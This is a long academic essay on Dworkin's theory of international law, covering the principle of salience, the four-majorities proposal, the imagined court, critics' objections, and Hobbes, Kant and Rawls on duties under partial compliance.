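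### When a state must join what others have agreed

The duty to mitigate does not tell a government what to do. A carbon tax, a system of tradable permits and a ban on coal might each slow climate change if every state adopted it, but a state that picks one alone will achieve little. Dworkin added the principle of salience to settle where to begin. It has four conditions:

1. A significant number of states take part in a practice.
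2. Those states contain a significant population.
3. They have agreed on the practice, by treaty or by some other form of coordination.
4. Wider adoption would make both the joining state and the international order more legitimate.

When all four hold, the remaining states have a pro tanto duty to join.

The principle does not define "significant". Dworkin had criticised consent theorists for not saying how many states must accept a custom before it binds the rest, and his own principle has the same gap. He was clearer about where agreed practices come from. In the lecture he said European states in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries could build on shared Christianity and shared legal ideas. Since 1945 the world has had the United Nations, which he called "an engine of salience". He did not want lawyers to think of it as just a big treaty.

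This principle does not require a state to follow a rule before enough other states have agreed to it. Dworkin accepted that a claim about international law can be unsound because there is no prospect that states in general will endorse it. The duty to mitigate is roughly a duty to help build agreement, which salience can turn into a duty to comply once enough states have agreed.

The article's fourth condition requires gains to both the state and the order, while Besson paraphrases it as requiring gains to either. The lecture mentions only the international system, whose legitimacy must improve "significantly". The difference should not usually matter, because if each state's legitimacy depends partly on the order's, improving the order helps every state in at least one respect. It does matter when joining would damage a state's legitimacy in some other respect.

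Israel and the NPT may be an example. Nearly every state belongs to the treaty, and its members contain about four-fifths of the world's people, so it easily meets the first three conditions. But the treaty recognises a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had tested a device before 1967, so Israel would have to give up its weapons to join. Suppose joining would make the international order more legitimate but leave Israelis more exposed to attack. Protecting citizens from attack is part of what makes a government legitimate. If Israel's legitimacy would suffer on balance, then under the article's wording it has no duty to join. Under the other two readings it has a pro tanto duty, which the danger might outweigh. Those readings seem better here, because a state with an outweighed duty still has a reason to seek security guarantees that would let it join.

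### Genocide and the veto

The Security Council can authorise force that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter would otherwise forbid, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. In the lecture, Dworkin asked whether the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could instead authorise an intervention to stop genocide.

Dworkin relied on a 1950 resolution often named after Dean Acheson, then the American Secretary of State. In it the General Assembly declared that it could recommend collective measures, including armed force, when disagreement among the permanent members kept the Security Council from acting. (Dworkin said it passed during a Soviet boycott, but that boycott was of the Security Council and had ended three months earlier.) He wanted a narrower version, under which the Assembly could authorise force to stop genocide but not to change borders. It would first have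 to ask the International Court of Justice whether the target government was guilty of crimes against humanity, and it would also need support from a majority of the Security Council.

Dworkin conceded that the Assembly has no such power on the consent theory. He thought it did on his own theory, because a lawyer should read the Charter in the way that makes best sense of the text given the four aims of international law. In a passage that Svantesson quotes, he added that these aims must be understood "in such a way as to make them compatible". An absolute ban on force protects countries from invasion but leaves people defenceless against their own government. An exception without safeguards would give powerful states an excuse to invade. Dworkin tries to serve both aims by requiring the intervening states to persuade the Assembly, the Council and the Court.

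The Kosovo bombing would not have met these conditions, because NATO asked for neither an Assembly vote nor an advisory opinion. NATO might have had the votes in the Council, where twelve of the fifteen members rejected a Russian draft condemning the bombing. The Assembly would have been harder because, as *General Assembly reforms to strengthen its effectiveness* explains, recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Court's speed is more worrying. It took seven months to deliver its 2004 opinion on the wall Israel was building in the West Bank, while the genocide in Rwanda lasted about a hundred days. Unless the Court worked much faster, Dworkin's procedure could have permitted a rescue only after most of the victims were dead.

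### A climate law passed by four majorities

Dworkin called his proposal for climate change "even more extreme". He wanted the General Assembly to resolve that a climate regime, including its allocation of emissions, could be enforced against all states if it won four majorities. With the UN's present membership, it would need the votes of:

- 97 of the 193 members of the General Assembly;
- states that together contain more than half of the world's people;
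- 8 of the 15 members of the Security Council;
- 3 of the Council's 5 permanent members.

The article extends the method to other international legislation and would have the International Court of Justice check that new laws do not intrude on matters better left to individual states.

Suppose China, France and the United Kingdom support a cap on emissions, while Russia and the United States oppose it. Today either opponent could veto a binding resolution in the Council. Under Dworkin's rule, the permanent members would approve the cap by three votes to two. If it also passed the other three tests, the United States would have to make its share of the cuts.

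The population test corrects for the Assembly's rule of one state, one vote. The 97 least populous members, a majority of the Assembly, contain fewer than one in twenty of the world's people. Others had proposed similar corrections before Dworkin. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) describes the "binding triad", which Richard Hudson of the Center for War/Peace Studies promoted for years. It would have counted states, the people they represented and the money they contributed to the UN. Hudson gave extra weight to the UN's main funders, whereas Dworkin gave it to members of the Security Council.

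Besson welcomes the attention to population, because treating states as equals can mean treating individuals unequally. But the test counts people through their governments, and many people had no say in choosing theirs. Besson suggests that non-governmental organisations could speak for people whose states are undemocratic, though she admits that these organisations are often not accountable to the people they claim to represent.

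The weakest part of the proposal is how the Assembly would get this power. Apart from matters such as the UN's budget, it can mostly only make recommendations. Amending the Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Council. Dworkin thought the Assembly could give itself the power by resolution, because vetoes had so often blocked the Council. Yet the UN is salient because nearly every state joined it, and what they joined was an organisation whose Assembly could not legislate. (The imagined court has a similar problem, since states made most of their agreements without expecting any court to enforce them.)

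The four majorities are also hard to reconcile with the principle of salience. Most UN members have joined the Rome Statute, but the parties contain well under half of the world's people and include only two permanent members of the Security Council, France and the United Kingdom. The treaty would therefore lack two of the four majorities, yet the article treats it as salient enough to bind every state. If a treaty can bind states that have not joined it without winning the four majorities, it is unclear why they should be required at all.

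### Three objections from democracy and diplomacy

Chilton thinks that the theory may explain why international law binds autocratic states that neglect their citizens. His objections are about democracies.

Suppose most voters in a democracy have thought about a climate treaty and oppose it. Chilton cites Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein's argument that cutting emissions now is in effect a payment to people in the future, who will probably be richer. Dworkin held that a legitimate government gives its citizens a voice. If the government may follow its voters and stay out, Chilton sees little difference between Dworkin's theory and the consent theory. If it must join anyway, he thinks Dworkin's theory may damage the legitimacy it was supposed to improve.

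Svantesson replies that Chilton makes the choice too stark. Dworkin's duty is only pro tanto, and popular participation is one of the four aims that states must weigh when they decide whether it applies. This answers the dilemma, since a duty that public opposition can sometimes outweigh neither depends on consent nor demands blind obedience. But Svantesson grants that Dworkin may not have fully explained how to weigh these aims, so the government in Chilton's example still does not know whether to join. Besson's view of consent helps a little. She sees a democratic state's consent as a way of treating people as equals when they reasonably disagree, and she gives it no role where basic equality and dignity are at stake. Voters' opposition would then matter a lot when states divide up emission cuts, but not at all when they decide whether to allow slavery.

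Chilton's next objection is about states that lose from cooperation. Dworkin described climate change as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by refusing, whatever the others do. Chilton points out that the payoffs differ between states, since Pacific island nations may face catastrophe while Russia and Canada may gain from a warmer climate. He considers the reply that a state should accept a loss on one treaty because it gains from the international system overall, but he doubts that elected officials can act against their citizens' interests in this way and still become more legitimate.

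Svantesson treats this as the first objection again and repeats his answer. He adds that the supposed gains are speculative, since refugees from ruined environments elsewhere could arrive in the countries that hoped to benefit. He may be right about the gains, but the two objections are different, because voters can support a treaty that costs them money or oppose one that would save them money. Dworkin's theory offers a better answer, since it never based the duty to mitigate on self-interest. If Canada did gain from warming, it would be profiting from a system that lets other countries flood, and on Dworkin's view that is a defect in its title to govern. This may be demanding for Canadians, but it explains why a state that loses from mitigation could still have a duty to mitigate.

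The last objection is that states will stop signing treaties if courts hold them to more than they thought they had agreed to. Chilton imagines the International Court of Justice ruling that American solitary confinement breaches human rights treaties, and he expects the United States to respond by weakening or leaving agreements. It reacted similarly when the Court ruled against it because American police had arrested foreigners without telling them they could contact their consulates, withdrawing from the protocol that gave the Court jurisdiction. Chilton thinks this reaction would be especially harmful to human rights, because the evidence suggests that treaties help mainly by giving campaigners at home a promise to hold their government to.

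Svantesson answers that treaties are often so vague that states cannot have had a precise meaning in mind when they signed, and that a broader reading would give campaigners a stronger promise to cite. He agrees that courts should not go so far that they scare states away. The consular case gives each of them some support. The United States left the protocol to escape the judges, but it stayed in the consular treaty and so remained bound by the rules. Its withdrawal should worry anyone who wants courts to adopt Dworkin's method, but it does not show that the method gets the law wrong, since a correct reading can still be unwise to announce. If states did sign fewer treaties, though, the principle of salience would apply to less, because it covers only practices that many states have already agreed on.

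### Which agreements deserve support

A government that accepts the principle of salience still has to decide whether a particular treaty qualifies. Critics complain that the principle leaves unclear how much improvement is enough. Joining a treaty costs money and reduces self-government, and the effort might do more good elsewhere. The word "significantly" in the lecture's version at least rules out trivial gains. The article's version omits it, so almost any improvement could create a duty that a government must weigh against the drawbacks of joining.

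Inferior agreements are a harder problem for the principle. The largest polluters might agree to divide emission permits according to how much each state already emits. Universal membership might be better than no agreement, but a fairer division could cut emissions just as much at the same total cost. As written, the principle may still require poor countries to join. This requirement is defensible if no other agreement has any chance of success. It is less defensible if the polluters chose the terms to suit themselves, because whichever powerful group agrees first then benefits from salience.

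The principle also imposes the same duty on every remaining state, regardless of its wealth or whether it helped cause the problem. A treaty can correct for this in its terms, as the Montreal Protocol did by giving developing countries an extra ten years to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. So the principle can be fair to states when the treaty is, but it gives a poor country no defence against an overly burdensome treaty.

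A state may also have to weigh its own citizens against foreigners. Some scholars have suggested that when a liberal democracy joins a human rights treaty, it can strengthen compliance abroad while its own record gets worse. If the article's "and" is taken literally, the democracy would have no duty to join if its legitimacy fell overall. Under the lecture's version, it would have a pro tanto duty to join, but the lecture doesn't settle how many violations at home it should accept to prevent a greater number abroad.

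All of this assumes that governments can predict what a treaty will do. Nearly everyone the International Criminal Court charged in its first two decades was African, while the leaders of powerful states faced little risk of prosecution. Whether universal membership would make the international order more legitimate depends partly on whether it would change this pattern, which nobody can determine from the text of the Rome Statute.

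## Whether an imagined court can show what is owed now

A government deciding whether to join the Rome Statute might reasonably ask whether wider membership would make the International Criminal Court more even-handed. If Dworkin's imagined court existed, universal membership would clearly be an improvement, because the court's sanctions would reach the United States and Russia as well as Sudan. But the government has to decide without those sanctions in place, so it can rely on the imagined court's answer only if it accepts Dworkin's final premise, that whatever the court could rightly enforce is law that binds states now.

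Dworkin asked whether the court's non-existence was a serious objection, and replied that he was not using the court, at least at first, to persuade anyone to accept international law. He thought it made sense to develop a theory that powerful states would probably reject, because even they now appeal to international law to justify themselves, and because a crisis such as climate change might soon make politicians want a better account of it. He also denied that the theory's poor prospects showed it was wrong. He called the effect of lack of support "retail, not wholesale", meaning that it could defeat a particular rule, through the principle of salience, but not the whole theory.

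These answers are about whether states will accept the theory. A government could accept all of the theory and still doubt that a rule designed for a world with effective sanctions suits one without them.

### When a rule depends on the sanctions behind it

In March 2009 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, over crimes in Darfur. Within days his government expelled thirteen foreign aid organisations, which delivered roughly half the aid in Darfur. The court has no police, and Bashir stayed in power for another ten years and visited several countries whose governments had a duty to arrest him.

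Suppose the imagined court could rightly enforce a rule that states must support warrants against sitting heads of state. Its sanctions would have left Bashir little to gain by retaliating. In 2009 the warrant had no such sanctions behind it, so a government deciding whether to support it had to consider whether people in Darfur would lose food and medicine. Supporters can fairly say that Bashir was to blame for expelling aid groups, and that prosecuting him might deter other leaders. But these arguments depend on actual conditions, and the imagined court's verdict adds nothing to them.

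Robert Shope named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978. It arises when philosophers define what someone should do by what would be true in better conditions, and the better conditions change the answer. Suppose we say that a sick woman should do whatever she would do if she knew everything. She would then not need to see a doctor, but as things are she should see one. Peter Railton's solution was to ask what the all-knowing version of a person would want her actual, ignorant self to do.

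Dworkin could make a similar change by asking what the judges of the imagined court would advise states to do in this world, knowing that nobody will enforce the advice. They would not recommend a rule that does harm when no sanctions enforce it, so Dworkin would avoid the fallacy. However, advisers can recommend anything that would be good to do, including doubling foreign aid, so he would lose the limit that a court places on what counts as law.

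### Agreements that states made without a court

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The United States and the United Kingdom voted for it while the American South had racial segregation by law and Britain ruled colonies where most people could not vote. Eleanor Roosevelt, who had chaired the drafting commission, told the Assembly that the text was not a treaty and did not state legal obligations. Almost certainly, neither government would have supported the declaration, or the binding covenants that followed in 1966, if a court with compulsory jurisdiction could have enforced them.

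Both governments' later conduct supports this. The United States did not join the covenant on civil and political rights until 1992, when it also declared that Americans could not rely on the covenant directly in their own courts. Britain ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1951 but accepted the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights only in 1966.

The imagined court is a problem for the principle of salience, which binds the remaining states to a practice because many others have agreed on it. In 1948 states agreed on a text with no court to enforce it. If the imagined court enforces that text, it enforces an arrangement that some of those states would have refused, and it is hard to see how that arrangement became salient.

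A defender of Dworkin can reply that the court adds only a remedy, just as a loan agreement means the same thing whether or not the lender can afford to sue. This reply works well for the declaration's ban on slavery, which means much the same with or without a judge. It works less well for Article 24, which gives everyone a right to rest and leisure, including "periodic holidays with pay". If the delegates had expected judgments and sanctions, they would have argued about how many days, for which workers, and whether poor countries had to provide as many as rich ones. They were able to agree on broad wording partly because it committed their governments to so little. An interpreter who treats that wording as ready to enforce has to make decisions that the states never made.

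The principle also becomes less useful. One reason to build on an existing agreement, even an imperfect one, is that many governments already support it, which makes it more likely to work. Those governments may stop supporting it if lawyers interpret it using assumptions the governments reject.

### Dworkin's earlier imaginary judge

In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin had already imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who knows his country's entire legal and political history, has superhuman skill in moral philosophy and never runs out of time. Many readers objected that no real judge could reason like this. Dworkin answered that Hercules asks the same questions as ordinary judges but can work out more fully the answers they have to approximate.

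But Hercules works on real legal materials. If he had decided *Riggs v. Palmer*, the case of the murdering heir, he would have had to work with the actual New York statute on wills, the earlier judgments, and the powers that New York courts had. He could not have reasoned as if the state had an office that checked every will for foul play. With the imagined court, Dworkin improves the legal system that the judge is supposed to interpret, as well as the judge.

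Jovanović (2015), in *Dworkin on International Law*, thinks this approach breaks with Dworkin's own method. Dworkin's judges assess domestic law against standards that belong to their own political community. Jovanović objects that Dworkin assesses international law against law that might develop in the distant future. He also thinks Dworkin abandons the practices that international institutions have built up, although Dworkin's general theory treats respect for such practices as a key part of legality.

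Jovanović finds an example in Dworkin's treatment of Kosovo. Dworkin drew support from the favourable reception of the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. That reception came only after 2001, but NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. Elsewhere Dworkin had insisted that officials must apply legal standards already in place, not ones made up afterwards. The doctrine is also awkward support for NATO's bombing, because the version the UN adopted in 2005 leaves the use of force to the Security Council.

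Dworkin might say that international law is too young to give an interpreter much settled practice to respect. He dated its effective rebirth to 1945, when states signed the UN Charter. But by the time he wrote, it had almost seventy years of treaties and judgments, and he may have underestimated how far they had already limited sovereignty. Jovanović accuses him of attacking an outdated picture of sovereignty. If Jovanović is right, Dworkin had more existing law to interpret than he thought, and so less need to imagine a different legal system.

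### A real duty that other considerations outweigh

Dworkin could accept much of this and say that the court identifies only pro tanto duties. On this view, governments in 2009 had a real duty to support the warrant against Bashir, but the danger to people in Darfur may have outweighed it.

People do have duties that can be outweighed, and an outweighed duty usually leaves something still owed. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take an injured stranger to hospital has acted rightly, but she still owes the friend an explanation, and perhaps a visit. But if a government declines to follow a rule because following it alone would have done harm and no good, it is hard to say whom the government should apologise to, or for what. It seems more accurate to say that it never had a duty to follow the rule.

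The reply also makes the imagined court less useful. If unfavourable conditions often outweigh the duties the court identifies, a legal adviser must still work out what compliance would do in actual conditions. Once she has done that, she can tell what is owed now without knowing how the court would have ruled.

Dworkin had another reason to be wary of this reply, because he wanted to use his theory against the Bush administration. In August 2002, lawyers in the American Justice Department had argued that necessity could justify interrogators in breaking the law against torture. If duties under international law routinely give way in hard circumstances, arguments like theirs become stronger than Dworkin intended.

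He could correctly answer that the ban on torture is different. A government that stops torturing prisoners helps them at once, whether or not other governments do the same, so the imagined court's ruling also holds in the real world. But it holds only because the case against torture never depended on the court's sanctions.

### Using the court only to separate law from morality

Bustamante offers a more modest defence of the court, calling it a "regulative idea", Kant's term for an idea that guides an inquiry without describing anything that exists. On this reading, Dworkin imagined the court only to separate legal questions from other moral questions. The answers to those legal questions come from treaties, customs and the real dangers of a world of sovereign states.

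Some of Dworkin's reasoning fits this reading. Lefkowitz notes that Dworkin worried that a legal right to stop atrocities without the Security Council's approval would give states a pretext for aggressive wars, and that he cited the 2003 invasion of Iraq. (Lefkowitz finds this an odd example, since the American and British governments did not offer a humanitarian justification before they invaded.) The imagined court could have examined the invaders' excuse and punished them if it was false. So the danger that worried Dworkin arises when there is no such court, and he let it count in deciding what the law is.

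But enforcement also affects which questions count as legal rather than moral. Suppose most large emitters have agreed to limit their emissions, and a judge must decide whether to hold Canada, which has not joined, to the same limits. If the judge can enforce the limits against everyone, Canada has little ground for complaint. If her orders would in practice constrain only Canada and a few other states that tend to obey courts, Canada has a much stronger complaint of unfairness, and she may have no right to enforce the limits at all. A court's right to enforce a rule against one party therefore depends on how much power it has over the others.

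The natural solution is to ask what a court could rightly order with the rest of the world as it is. Real courts already answer that question. In 1980 the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the Americans it was holding hostage in Tehran, although the court had no means of making Iran obey. Nobody thinks the judges could also have ordered Iran to be more generous to its neighbours. They could distinguish legal duty from generosity without worldwide sanctions, which suggests that a lawyer can too.

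Accepting this change would leave Dworkin with a less ambitious theory. A lawyer who takes the content of international law from real practice will usually reach the same conclusions as a positivist who looks for a consensus among states. She will find little support for Dworkin's claim that the General Assembly may give itself the power to make climate law by four majorities, though he wanted a new philosophy partly to reach conclusions like that one.

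### Relying on what states have already accepted

The principle of salience also helps Dworkin's defence. It applies only when many states have already agreed on a practice, so the imagined court cannot invent a rule that no state has adopted and declare it binding. Dworkin also let a rule's authority depend on its prospects of wide acceptance. He must have meant its prospects in this world, since the imagined court could force states to accept the rule.

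The principle's last condition, that wider adoption would improve legitimacy, is difficult because a defender has to say whether it applies to the imagined court's world or the actual one. Almost any well-drafted treaty would pass in the imagined world, where selective prosecution and cheating have largely disappeared. To show that a treaty passes in the actual world, a lawyer needs evidence of what it does in practice, and such evidence is often disputed.

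Dworkin's defenders should choose this world, because otherwise the condition would not exclude treaties that sound good but work badly. But duties would then change with the evidence. Suppose researchers found that the International Criminal Court was prolonging civil wars because leaders who faced prosecution refused to negotiate. States outside the Rome Statute might then lose their duty to join, even though the treaty's text had not changed. If the court later improved its methods, the duty might return. That may be sensible as a moral view, but people usually expect law to be more stable.

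### Whether self-interest or morality supports the theory

Even if the imagined court cannot serve Dworkin's purpose, he still has the duty to mitigate, which seems to apply to states as they are. Scarffe (2016) disputes even this foundation in *"A New Philosophy for International Law" and Dworkin's Political Realism*. He argues that Dworkin's article replaces the moral account of law readers had come to expect from him with a form of political realism. By this he means that states, in Dworkin's account, have a self-interested reason to support the international order, because doing so makes their own rule more legitimate. He does not mean that Dworkin favours power politics. In Bustamante's summary of Scarffe's argument, human dignity trumped other state interests in Dworkin's earlier books but becomes one value among several in this article.

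If Scarffe were right, it would be even harder to justify inferring present duties from what the imagined court would decide. A state that follows rules out of self-interest has good reason to follow them when violations bring sanctions, but often much less reason when they don't.

But a government that wants to deserve its citizens' obedience has a different motive from one that wants more territory or trade. Bustamante replies that Scarffe and Christiano both wrongly attribute to Dworkin what he calls the indifference thesis, the idea that a state can be fully legitimate while caring nothing for foreigners. He quotes Dworkin as saying that people everywhere have a moral responsibility to protect those in other countries from genocide and war crimes, and that governments fail their own citizens when they define sovereignty in a way that stops them from helping to meet that responsibility.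 A Norwegian can do little by herself about a massacre abroad, but her government can do more, and on this view it owes it to her to try.

Christiano would still rather base international law directly on duties to strangers. Bustamante replies by appealing to Dworkin's belief in the unity of value. If each moral claim draws its support from the others, international law has no independent purposes to rest on. This argument will persuade few people who do not already share Dworkin's view. People who reject that view can still accept the more ordinary point that a government should help its citizens do what they ought to do.

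Bustamante's defence makes it more important to distinguish law from morality. Christiano had complained that Dworkin's theory leaves out duties to relieve world poverty. Bustamante includes them, since citizens who ought to help the poor abroad need their governments to act. But a lawyer still needs a way to tell which of these duties are legal, and Dworkin's was the imagined court. Başak Çali had already objected in 2009 that international law lacks the kind of central coercive institution that Dworkin's theory seemed to require. Bustamante assumes, for the sake of argument, that imagining such an institution solves the worst of this problem, but that is the step that most needs defending.

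He does successfully defend a moral reason for governments to improve the international system, which they can act on by negotiating, paying for institutions or supporting a court's jurisdiction. That reason is a good basis for a duty to help build a better system, but a weaker one for a duty to comply now with rules made for that system.

### If international law is not yet law

Lefkowitz accepts Dworkin's theory of law for the sake of argument and reaches a conclusion that Dworkin did not consider. He reads Dworkin as setting two conditions for a genuine legal system. Its institutions must satisfy the rule of law, and its officials must value the rule of law because it helps to treat every person with equal concern and respect. Lefkowitz doubts that the international system meets either condition.

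On institutions, Lefkowitz finds that powerful states face fewer constraints than weak ones, and that governments increasingly prefer informal arrangements, which are harder to monitor, to treaties. When the Security Council began putting people on its list of Al-Qaida and Taliban associates, it gave them no due process. It later created an ombudsperson to review their cases, but one holder of the post resigned in 2021, citing continued unfairness and heavy reliance on secret evidence. He thinks the worst defect is the shortage of independent courts with standing authority that every state accepts.

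If the absence of a court like the one Dworkin imagines is a main reason to doubt that states have a legal system, supposing that the court exists cannot remove the doubt. Imagining the court might show what the law would be if there were a legal system, but Dworkin needs it to show that there is law already.

Lefkowitz's standard may be too strict. Jack Goldsmith and Daryl Levinson point out that constitutional law has a similar weakness, because nobody stands above the state to make it obey its own constitution. Yet few people conclude that the American constitution is not law. Lefkowitz replies that courts play a far larger part in American constitutional disputes than in disputes between states. That is true, but this is a difference of degree, and he does not say how much court supervision is enough.

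Lefkowitz's doubt about officials rests on Dworkin's comparison of judges to authors who each write one chapter of the same novel and try to continue it in the best way. Lefkowitz imagines a contributor called Amber who thinks the novel is a romance. The others keep ignoring or rewriting her chapters, and eventually she has to consider that they are writing a mystery. An official who reads the UN Charter as a charter for individual rights may be in Amber's position if most of her colleagues think international law exists to protect states, or to hold them to what they have agreed. Those colleagues will accept the official's conclusions only when these happen to match their own.

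Dworkin expected lawyers to disagree deeply and still share a legal system, so disagreement among officials is weaker evidence that they lack one than it first appears. Lefkowitz recognises that it is hard to tell a genuine rule that people often break from one that was never in force. He claims only that international officials may have good reason to doubt that their system is legal, and he leaves the full proof for later work.

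If those doubts are justified, officials have reason to adopt the strategic reasoning that Lefkowitz recommends, which sometimes means declining to answer a legal question. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence, with its survival at stake. Lefkowitz says judges in a genuine legal system may not leave such a question unanswered. But either answer might have damaged the Court's ability to do good later, and in a system that is not yet legal, that could be reason enough not to answer.

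At other times an official might tell a noble lie about what the law is. Lefkowitz's example is the *Tadić* case of 1995, in which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that international criminal law also covers civil wars. The majority cited state practice, some of it not very relevant, and one dissenting judge accused them of legislating. The tribunal's president later came close to admitting that the majority had wanted to make the law more humane. States then adopted the majority's position in the Rome Statute. Lefkowitz does not claim to know that the judges were lying, but he thinks they may have been morally justified if they were.

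Dworkin thought the Bush administration's lawyers had a bad theory of what international law requires. Lefkowitz thinks their real view was that international rules give a powerful state no reason to act against its interests. To answer that view, Dworkin would have to show that the international system satisfies the rule of law, which a better interpretation of the Geneva Conventions would not do.

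Recommending noble lies in print is awkward, and Lefkowitz suggests that officials who refuse on moral grounds to enforce the law should perhaps not talk about it too much. The *Tadić* judgment influenced later law because governments and lawyers took it for an honest statement of existing law. If they came to think that judges regularly invented law for good ends, the next such judgment would have less influence, and governments that disliked it would have an easy excuse to ignore it.

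## What is owed when others may not comply

A government that wants to improve the international order must decide how to act while its rivals carry on as before. Philosophers wrote about this kind of problem long before Dworkin imagined his court. Most had individuals in mind, but several used relations between states as their example of life without a common government.

### Wanting peace without disarming alone

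Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that people can discover "laws of nature" through reason even where nobody governs them. They should seek peace, keep their agreements, treat one another as equals and take their disputes to an arbitrator. Hobbes thought these laws always bind *in foro interno*, in conscience, so everyone must want them to take effect. They bind *in foro externo*, in outward action, only where there is enough security, because someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would just "make himself a prey to others".

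For Hobbes, the duty in conscience requires an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" to keep the laws of nature. He thought that if people are confident others will keep these laws but refuse to keep them themselves, they are seeking war. His second law requires people to give up as much of their liberty as they would want others to give up, provided the others are willing too. A government that persuades its rivals to disarm and then keeps its own weapons breaks this law.

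Hobbes also limited the excuses for breaking an agreement. Where no power stands over both parties and neither has done its part, a reasonable suspicion that the other will cheat makes the agreement void. But if one party has already performed, the other must too. The suspicion must also come from something new, because a fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse them from performing. So a state that signs an arms treaty with a rival it has always distrusted cannot later leave because of that distrust. This rule is weak because each party judges its own fears, and a government that wants to leave a treaty can usually find a new fear to cite.

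Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. He thought their rivalry caused less misery than a war of every individual against every other, because kings protected their subjects' work, but nuclear weapons have made that view harder to believe.

### When restraint pays

Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to build a new missile. If neither builds it, each gets a payoff of 4. If both build it, each gets 2, because they have spent a lot of money and are no safer. If only one builds it, the other gets 0 and the builder gets either 3 or 5, depending on how useful the advantage would be.

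| One state's payoff | The other restrains itself | The other proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| It proceeds | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If the other state restrains itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average. If a state that proceeds alone gets 3, proceeding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint therefore has the higher expected value only when *p* is greater than two thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each state would prefer to restrain itself if it were confident enough that the other would too.

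If a lone proceeder gets 5, proceeding is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Restraint would be worth more only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible because *p* is a probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would proceed and get 5.

A regime could change these payoffs by imposing a guaranteed penalty of 2.5 on any state that proceeds. In the assurance game, proceeding would then yield 0.5 if the other state restrains itself and −0.5 if it doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would yield 2.5 or −0.5. Restraint would still yield 4 or 0, so it would be better in both games whatever the other state does. Any guaranteed penalty above 2 has this effect. Hobbes likewise wanted a punishment "greater than the benefit" people expect from breaking their agreements.

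Smaller penalties can help too. A penalty of 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma makes restraint worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds one half. A weak regime can therefore make restraint worthwhile for parties that trust each other enough, even where trust alone would not.

In both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, the ideal standard forbids either state from building the missile, and Dworkin's imagined court could order them not to. Before a regime exists to enforce such an order, a government that considers only its own payoffs should hold back in the assurance game if it is fairly confident that its rival will too, but should never hold back in the prisoner's dilemma. Advising that government requires knowing what a state would gain by cheating and how likely the rival is to cheat. The ideal standard includes neither fact because effective enforcement would make both irrelevant.

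### Why helping to build is different

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, both states would prefer 4 each to 2 each. Suppose that negotiating and funding a regime with adequate penalties would reduce each state's payoff by 0.5, and that the regime would raise it by 2 if it came into force. Helping to build the regime is then worthwhile for a state whose help raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. The state can keep building missiles during the talks, so it loses 0.5 if they fail, whereas it would lose 2 by restraining itself alone.

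Governments often write treaties to protect states that join before others do. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. A state can therefore ratify early without being bound by the full treaty while its rivals stay out.

This calculation gives a state a self-interested reason to help, but not yet a duty. In his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that people who cannot avoid one another have a duty to leave the state of nature and live under common laws. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, emphasise that Kant treated this claim as a postulate of practical reason, a basic moral demand and not merely good advice for people who want to be safe.

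Kant was less worried than Hobbes about bad behaviour. He thought that even well-meaning people would disagree about their rights, and that without a common authority each could only impose their own opinion on the others. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) explains why Kant thought a legislature, a court and a means of enforcement were all necessary. In the lectures Ripstein quotes, Kant told people to stop trying "to seek right according to your own judgment".

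Two honest fishing nations may agree not to take each other's fish but disagree about where the boundary between their waters runs. Even if they trusted each other more, they would still need a treaty, a judge or both to settle where each may fish. This reason for building institutions does not depend on the payoffs in the missile example.

Kant was closer to Hobbes on compliance. He wrote that nobody has to respect another person's possessions without an assurance that the other will do the same. He also thought individuals could force one another to accept a common government, but he did not extend this to states, since they already have lawful constitutions at home. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he proposed that states join a voluntary league, which they have a duty to help build, though nobody has the right to force them to do so.

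In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), John Rawls describes a natural duty of justice with two parts. People must support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us", and they must help to create "just arrangements not yet established", at least when doing so does not burden them too much. Rawls calls the duty natural because it holds whether or not anyone has agreed to it. He distinguishes it from obligations, which arise from voluntary acts such as making promises or accepting the benefits of a fair scheme.

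If states have a similar duty, a government cannot escape it by refusing to sign anything. But the duty to comply applies only to institutions that exist. Where no regime exists, Rawls's principle supports a duty to help build one, provided this does not demand too much. He did not specify how much is too much. In the missile example, a loss of 0.5 seems acceptable for a gain of 2, but giving up missiles alone could leave a country open to attack. Rawls thought people who do more than duty requires can deserve admiration, so a state might be admirable for disarming alone even though it owed this to no one.

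### When the other builders stay away

Building a regime is also a joint project, and other states may refuse to help. Valentini (2021), in *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances*, argues that Rawls's duty becomes less demanding as injustice caused by non-compliance gets worse. If others will do so little that one person's fair share achieves nothing, that person is permitted to do nothing. She writes about individuals and the distribution of wealth, but the argument would apply equally to a small country paying for inspectors whom no major power will admit.

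Valentini imagines that 30 per cent of the British population fail to do their share of reforming an unjust system, and that the other 70 per cent could make up the difference with a modest sacrifice. She thinks justice requires them to do so only if something such as a contract or a professional role gives them that responsibility. Otherwise, their reason to do more comes from beneficence, the duty to help others with one's own resources.

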